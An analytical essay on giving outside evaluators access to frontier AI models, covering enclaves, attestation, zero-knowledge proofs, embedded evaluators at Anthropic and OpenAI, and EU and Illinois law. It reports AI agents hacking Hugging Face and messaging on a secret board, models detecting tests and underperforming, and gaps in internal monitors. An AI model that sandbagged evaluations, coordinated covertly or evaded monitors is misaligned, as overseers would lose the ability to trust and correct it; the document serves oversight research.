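An evaluator could run a perfect test on the wrong model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has an incentive to submit a well-behaved version for evaluation and sell a more useful one. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, then changed how the engine controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, since it normally knows when one is taking place and controls which model answers.

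An enclave can solve part of this problem by computing a hash of the weights it receives and including that hash in the signed results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing these results in a public registry, where users could check whether the model they are talking to has passed an audit. Its prototype ran on Amazon's cloud.

Users can check this, though, only if the live service also attests to its model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined provides this kind of hardware proof through its API. Google sells enclaves to cloud customers but doesn't offer the same protection for ordinary requests to Gemini. An audit's hash currently identifies the model inside the enclave but not what runs outside it.

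Bucknall and colleagues suggest that, as a simpler first step, the developer give each version an arbitrary identification number. This reveals nothing about the model and would prevent honest mix-ups, but it depends on the developer using the numbers truthfully.

A regulator could also check by sampling. An inspector would collect replies from the public service, feed the same inputs to the audited model in the enclave, and see whether it could have produced them. If the developer used a different model for a share *s* of replies, the chance of finding at least one mismatch among *k* random samples would be

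1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With *s* = 1%, 300 samples would give a 95% chance of catching at least one reply from the wrong model. This assumes that the inspector can always recognise such a reply. In practice, the software picks tokens partly at random and different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the inspector would need token probabilities and some tolerance for small differences.

Matching weights don't guarantee matching behaviour. A developer can change the model's hidden instructions or add filters without altering the weights. Conversely, storing the same weights less precisely changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. A changed hash is still useful to an evaluator running a continuous monitor, as a sign that the probe may need refitting.

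### Keeping the tests secret from the developer

Developers' secrets have received most of the attention in proposals for secure access. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators' secrets matter as much, and they define the conflict using sets. *P*<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs from the owner. *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> are the same for the other side. A mutual privacy problem exists when both

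*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub>

contain something. In a test with a lie probe, the activations belong to the first overlap, because the owner guards them and the evaluator needs them. The evaluator's code belongs to the second. The evaluator wants to hide it, while the owner wants to check that it won't copy the weights.

A developer that learns the test can train for it, deliberately or by accident. A leaked test on biological weapons could also help someone build such a weapon. Evaluators already limit what they reveal for these reasons. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers. Some developers promise not to store an evaluator's requests, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this.

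Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can weaken the evaluation, because the developer often knows best how to test its model. After reading one outside evaluation of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could share more about the model instead, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the company knows. For internal monitors, an evaluator could also share several probes with the developer and keep one secret.

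Secret tests also make it harder for the public to judge the evaluator's work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could inspect evaluators' methods. They also consider a trusted intermediary that sees everything from both sides and passes on only what each is entitled to know. Using an intermediary requires no special hardware, but the developer must give up some control, and both sides must agree on whom to trust.

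An enclave replaces some of that trust with hardware, but much of it can remain, as Google's pilot shows. The engineers couldn't reduce all of Gemini's code to functions on the approved list, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't confirm the hidden parts kept its prompts secret. The evaluators also couldn't rebuild some of the system software to check its hashes, because the build process uses private signing keys.

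Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, which weakens the usual argument for enclaves. That argument is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to break the guarantee, and both have little reason to. If an organisation chosen by the evaluator verified the report instead, that would address part of this weakness without any advance in hardware. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' assets, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

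### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. A developer could publish a hash of its weights and later prove that a model with that hash produced a certain reply, or that its activations gave a certain probe score. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. If developers attached these proofs to live replies, outsiders could also check whether the deployed model is the one that was tested.

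The main obstacle is the amount of computing power needed to generate the proof. The proof has to cover every step of the computation, and the 70-billion-weight model performs roughly 70 billion multiplications per token. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs "prohibitive" and treats enclaves as the efficient alternative.

Proving only the probe's part would take far less computation, because a linear probe on one vector needs 8,192 multiplications, over eight million times fewer than the model needs for one token. Such a proof would show that the developer had applied the agreed probe correctly to some activations, but not that the activations came from the right model. *INTCC* also uses zero-knowledge proofs for a limited purpose, which is to show that an analyst's commands followed the agreed rules without revealing the analyst's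 methods to the data's owner.

Zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't automatically protect the evaluator either. The developer holds the weights, so it normally has to create the proof, and it needs the inputs to do so. Bucknall and colleagues examined two proposals for audits based on such proofs and found that both assume the developer can see the whole audit.

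## What happens when private evaluators work inside the developer?

In 2026, leading developers gave outside evaluators a desk, a company laptop and a contract. This was simpler than using a secure enclave, which no pilot has yet used to read activations from a closed model. These embedded evaluators, as the companies call them, can study training records, examine the company's own monitors and ask staff what went wrong. The company still decides who comes in and has a say in what they publish.

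### Testing by permission

Before 2026, developers generally filled all four roles themselves. They stored the weights, ran any internal monitors, read the results and decided how to respond. Outsiders mostly sent the model questions and reported on its answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts that show how this worked there.

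Outside organisations tested early versions of OpenAI's models for skills such as hacking and tendencies such as deception. Some used versions with fewer safeguards, and some read the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention access to activations. The evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Under the contract excerpts, the evaluators' own work, the outputs of any unreleased model and the terms of the contract itself were all confidential, so an evaluator who complied couldn't tell readers what restrictions applied.

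OpenAI also asked outsiders to review how it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It adopted some of the changes to the procedure that reviewers recommended. It didn't ask them to repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside the leading developers have the equipment and skills to do so. Letting reviewers work on OpenAI's own machines would solve the equipment problem.

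Private evaluators still needed developers' permission to test models in 2026. In June, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, including a version without guardrails. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the test because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Lawyers might need to check the post for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team should approve a safety finding.

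### From remote tests to a desk in the office

By then METR had also begun to assess whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company told it how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. A METR staff member also spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found previously unknown gaps.

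Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposed that outsiders assess a model's training by examining intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. This would be important for internal monitors because someone who sees only the finished model can't tell whether training has taught it to avoid a particular probe.

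After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI let three outsiders work on its premises for a total of six days to study how the agents had behaved. Two were METR staff, and the third, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, worked for METR on contract. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the text.

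The time limit was probably a greater constraint than the redactions. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. To finish in six days, three people reading for ten hours a day would each have needed to read about 390 messages an hour. The investigators were also studying an attack that had already happened, whereas a monitor is supposed to detect an attack while there is still time to act.

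In September 2026, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause serious harm inside the company before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and these are hard to judge from outside.

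In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on September 12, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Both companies also accepted outside evaluation under a White House accord.

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Four days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include allowing time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

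### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR was the first to receive its new employee-level access. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms in detail. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. The company compared the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside large banks.

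Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports but kept the right to redact material before publication. It said it would redact only narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access and free use of their models.

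The first major assessment from this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The redaction terms were wider this time and let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

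The access changed what the public learned. Anthropic's public risk report in August had acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

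In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had much less basis for that disagreement.

METR's previous review of Anthropic shows why a formal veto can matter less than one might expect. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had relied entirely on its internal risk report and so had much less to reveal. In the later review, METR had deeper access and lost its best evidence, even though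 Anthropic had announced that it would no longer veto publication.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI named its own embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their different tasks, quoting OpenAI and the assessors. Several of the tasks involve checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training. METR will study a run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks well.

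| Evaluator | Task | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment | Model internals |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
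| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documentation |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must first approve each of them and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

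Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The 2025 contracts similarly kept the outputs of unreleased models confidential. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, the ban on publishing covers the models for which those risks matter most.

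The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take a dispute to the committee, either directly or after trying OpenAI's executives. This lets someone outside OpenAI's management see the full results, which is better than leaving oversight to the people whose work is under review. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so it can't replace an outside regulator.

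Apollo Research has more people and time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They plan to publish two reports, one on what training encourages and one on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights, and they remove one of the worst features of the 2025 contracts, whose terms were themselves confidential.

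METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and decide which searches and experiments to try. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to do a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication delays that give OpenAI time to respond.

### Who can look inside the model?

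Of the four OpenAI assessors, only Goodfire has a published remit that explicitly includes analysing model internals, which it will do with its own interpretability software. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Among the four roles, Goodfire gets a share of operation, while OpenAI remains the main reader and decides what to do.

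Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weaker as verification because a company can choose how much to disclose about problems its own contractor finds. If OpenAI also uses Goodfire's tools to adjust training, another evaluator would need to check the result with a separate probe.

The other remits are less clear about internal access. A checkpoint contains a full set of weights, but "access to a checkpoint" can mean anything from sending it questions to recording its activations. METR's remit refers to sampling checkpoints, which normally means having them generate replies. Apollo will receive the tools and computing power for independent testing, and one of its questions is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Answering this thoroughly would mean comparing written reasoning with internal readings, at least for some models.

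Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in January help show why. Six weeks is about 30 business days before holidays, which is long enough for their highest level, AL3, which requires more than 20. But Transluce has described access to a model's replies and written reasoning, which they place at the lowest level, AL1. Its access to OpenAI's tests, transcripts and safety documents goes well beyond the minimal information provided at AL1.

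Anthropic's arrangement is broader in principle, because METR has roughly the same tools as the company's risk teams. If those tools include ways to read activations, METR could presumably use them. But its first assessment was about the pace of research, and an evaluator needs project records and interviews more than a lie probe to learn whether AI is speeding up a company's work. Even very deep employee-like access can therefore produce no outside check on the hidden evaluation awareness that Anthropic has reported in its own models.

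### Whom may the evaluators talk to?

OpenAI's critics have focused more on assessors' access to employees than on their access to model activations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

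This could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, since someone worried about a monitor may not want managers to know they raised the concern. It could also weaken a check on internal readings, because if the training records are incomplete, the engineer who ran the training may be the only person who knows which monitors influenced it.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, which are a real risk when evaluators are new to a complicated system. But it also lets OpenAI keep some true statements out of a report by declining to confirm them. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

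OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Developers also have good reasons to restrict access to Slack, where messages may include personal matters and research secrets unrelated to safety. A developer could reduce the risk of exposing them by opening only the channels about monitoring and safety incidents.

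Mowshowitz is pleased with OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced the company to admit them. But he concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September pledge, and that OpenAI seems to be retreating from the pledge by mentioning only the weaker White House accord. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The published terms support his conclusion about the pledge, because evaluators who can talk only to approved staff and can't use Slack don't have the access that OpenAI's own researchers rely on.

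### Verdicts without evidence

Anthropic's case for embedding evaluators starts from the fact that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information might help criminals, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. Embedded evaluators can study this information on the public's behalf and publish reasoned conclusions. This works best if readers can trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence, as they might trust an accountant who checks a company's books against established rules.

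AI safety has few established rules of that kind. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly check. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. They often can't tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks the field needs public evidence to develop standards at all. She works for METR, but the essay gives her personal views. METR's heavily redacted report appeared six weeks later.

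A simple calculation shows what readers lose. Suppose they believe there is a chance *π* that a model has a serious problem, and the evaluator misses such a problem with probability *m*. If the evaluator never raises a false alarm, then after a clean report the chance of a problem is

*πm* / (*πm* + 1 − *π*)

If the chance of a problem before the evaluation is *π* = 10%, a clean report lowers it to 2.2% when the evaluator misses one problem in five, but only to 8.2% when it misses four in five. Readers who can see the evidence and methods can judge the miss rate, *m*, for themselves. Other readers need a track record, which embedded evaluators don't yet have.

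The loss is greater when experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both it and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other specialists might have reached a different conclusion from the same facts. METR could say which important evidence it had and hadn't been able to discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

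Some redactions may still serve safety. If a company has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the details could help its competitors do the same, adding to concerns about the pace of AI. That reason applies less to internal monitors. A monitor's false-alarm rate or the number of lies it missed would do little to help a competitor build a better model. A contract could list such figures as results that the developer can't redact.

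### What standard should the terms meet?

Several proposals would make these arrangements easier to compare. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under, so readers of its final report will at least know what kind of access it had. Such a standard can expose a bad contract, but an evaluator could meet it without access to a model's activations.

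AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January, proposes a more ambitious scale of four AI Assurance Levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The OpenAI pilots fall far below the top level, because an evaluator who gets selected transcripts on a company-supplied device depends on the company to select them honestly. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, because someone who can search internal tools and question staff has more chances to notice that something is missing.

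The parity rule from Apollo and AVERI, which ties outsiders' access to that of the developer's own evaluators, adjusts automatically as methods improve. But it depends on knowing what the internal team did, and a developer could satisfy it by having that team do very little.

Apollo's work at OpenAI offers another way to set the terms. It begins with four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. What the evaluator needs to see depends on the claim. To check the third, Apollo needs records of internal use, and a single confirmed attempt would disprove it. Checking the fourth requires experiments in which someone who knows that a model has a hidden aim tests whether the monitors detect it.

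Writing down the claims first partly answers Cotra's objection that companies don't say anything precise enough to check, and it makes omissions easier to spot. A developer that wanted an outside check on an internal monitor could claim, for example, that its probe catches 90% of a named class of lies with one false alarm per 10,000 honest replies. The evaluator would then need the probe, its threshold and enough new examples to test both numbers. If the developer refused to provide any of these, the evaluator could report the claim as untested.

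### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

In all of these arrangements, the company chooses its evaluators. Most of the contracts are short, so it can also end the relationship by not renewing them. Transluce hopes for broader access to OpenAI in early 2027, but the two haven't settled the details. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict, even if nobody pressures it. Publishing a list of refused requests, as Transluce plans to do, makes it more awkward for the company to punish an inconvenient evaluator quietly.

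Declining payment removes one source of a developer's influence over an evaluator, but the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to assess a closed model. METR's record of its risk assessments describes those of GPT and Claude models as partnerships with the companies. METR assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, without the companies' involvement. Reading a closed model's internal states requires far more cooperation from the developer than ordinary queries do.

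Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will nonetheless fund the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on this one customer. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it could lose business if its evaluators made those customers nervous.

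The Information, as cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence. OpenAI's interest also shows how valuable interpretability skills have become to developers, who can try to hire the people best qualified to check them or buy their companies.

Admitting several evaluators could make up for weaknesses in any one of them. Suppose each has a 50% chance of finding a particular problem, and their mistakes are unrelated. If all four look for it, the chance that at least one finds it is

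1 − (1 − 0.5)^4 ≈ 94%

If each assessor looks in a different place, the chance stays at 50%. The tasks of OpenAI's assessors partly overlap. For example, Apollo and METR will both study training, and Apollo and Transluce will both look at tests for misbehaviour. But under the published remits, only Goodfire will read the model's internals, so if it misreads an activation, the other three may have no way to notice.

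It would be hard to add many more evaluators quickly. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of the companies' announcements name the same few evaluators. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. It is difficult to assemble a team that can interpret activations, run experiments on a huge model and keep two competitors' secrets separate.

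The shortage also weakens the threat of replacing a bad evaluator. If METR lost public confidence, a developer would have few comparable organisations to choose from, and a new one would need months to learn the company's systems. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of capacity. The money could train many more evaluators, though some would learn the job at a company that was paying their employer.

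## What access can governments demand, and should they hold it?

Governments can legally require developers to give access and punish those that refuse, while private evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. By December 2026, the European Union had gone furthest, with rules that let it demand a model's weights. Illinois had passed a law that will require the largest developers to hire private auditors from 2028. California and New York had also passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law requires an outside audit.

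### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require companies to correct problems.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if documents haven't settled the question. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", a large-scale danger from the most capable models, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

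Article 92 mentions access through software interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left room to argue about whether it covered weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, removes most of the doubt. It lets the Commission ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is in use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have.

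Activations are part of a model's state while it processes a text, so reading them with a probe is a way of inspecting that state, and steering is a way of modifying it, even though the regulation doesn't use the word "activations". A company would probably gain little by arguing that "system state" means only the settings of the surrounding software, because anyone who can run code on the weights can compute the activations.

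Two technical provisions would be particularly useful to someone running an internal-state monitor. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a company couldn't comply by offering an interface too slow to process thousands of transcripts. It can also require the company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which would let them keep a probe secret from the developer. The evaluators would still need a way to check that the logging was off.

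The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the AI Office can't demand weights for general exploration. This requirement fits a one-off test better than a monitor that runs all year. However, the regulation also provides for companies to share information in real time, with the Commission deciding how and for how long. A continuous feed of a monitor's scores might therefore be possible if the Commission could justify it for a particular evaluation.

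The Commission must also protect what it learns. Before appointing an outside expert, it must assess the expert's security arrangements, and the expert must promise to keep sensitive information confidential. Experts must also follow the EU treaty rule on professional secrecy, which binds officials even after they leave their jobs.

If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it generally can't disclose business secrets from the documents it obtains unless it finds an overriding public interest. The company can object within a week, but the Commission decides, subject to court review. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the developer holds the right to redact.

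These proceedings can also disclose companies' secrets. A company facing a fine can see the evidence against it, and the file may include competitors' documents. The company's staff see redacted versions, but a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read everything. These outside advisers must tell the Commission if, within three years, they go to work for the company or another firm in the same markets. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances.

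### What the EU code promises outside evaluators

Article 92 covers evaluations by the state, while the EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers those that a developer arranges. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or by other means.

The code's safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "adequate access" for the teams that evaluate a model. Under Appendix 3.4, this includes, as appropriate, activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The same list applies to in-house teams and independent outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5, which covers outside evaluators, doesn't repeat the list but requires developers to give them adequate access "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) interprets the code in the same way.

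The remaining differences between insiders and outsiders mainly concern security. Outside evaluators need their own security procedures and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer can run background checks on evaluators who might be able to read or change unreleased weights, but the code requires the same checks for employees.

A developer that wants to keep outsiders from reading activations would do better to rely on the words "as appropriate". The code defines an appropriate measure as one that suits its purpose, whether it is best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means what AI companies accept as the best method. If none of them lets outsiders read activations, each can cite the others to show that its refusal is normal.

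An outside evaluator has a good reply, though, in Appendix 3.2, which requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. The code's definition of deception includes a model recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. Anthropic has already steered its models' activations to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests. The evaluator could argue that such steering is now the state of the art, and that a test without it falls short of the code. The AI Office, or eventually a court, would have to decide whether this argument succeeds.

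Developers can also skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process. They can skip it too if they search early for qualified evaluators, such as through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can analyse the internals of a frontier model, so this second exemption could matter most for tests that need activations.

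### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask for access to models. OpenAI voluntarily gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos became a source of friction. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier promised that the Commission would get access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers took effect.

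The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

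In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German report, describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Internal-state monitors are one possible response to that problem. A company can describe its monitors in a letter, but the Commission would need access to the model to find out how well they work.

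None of these steps was a demand for access under Article 92. The same newsletter describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urged the EU to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter suggests that the Commission hadn't publicly begun its own evaluation.

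The slow start is partly due to the law itself. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the documents it has gathered are insufficient, so it has to ask for documents first. It can skip this step when investigating a systemic risk. The Office also prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

A shortage of staff may be a bigger obstacle. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. That is about one for each company that received a request in August. If the AI Office assigned all 36 people to examinations, in teams of six like METR's at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI, it could examine six developers at once. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain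 recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

### Laws in the United States

Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin a year later. They apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

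Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is complying. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other.

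The Act defines model weights, but its description of what an auditor can see includes neither weights nor activations. The restrictions on notes and copies suggest that legislators were thinking mainly of documents. An auditor's power to demand activations would probably depend on what the developer had promised. If the developer's framework commits it to running a lie probe on the AI agents it uses internally, an auditor could argue that checking this promise requires the probe, its threshold and some activations. If the framework doesn't mention internal monitors, the auditor has little reason to ask for them, so a developer can limit the audit by promising less.

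The state sees even less. The developer publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer has to keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to read it. The Act does exempt any unredacted audit reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some.

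Another provision could give a monitor's alarm legal consequences. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An internal-state monitor might produce the first evidence of such deception. A single alarm wouldn't normally trigger the deadline, because most alarms are false when lies are rare. A developer could also avoid learning the facts by not investigating its alarms, though an outside reader would make that harder.

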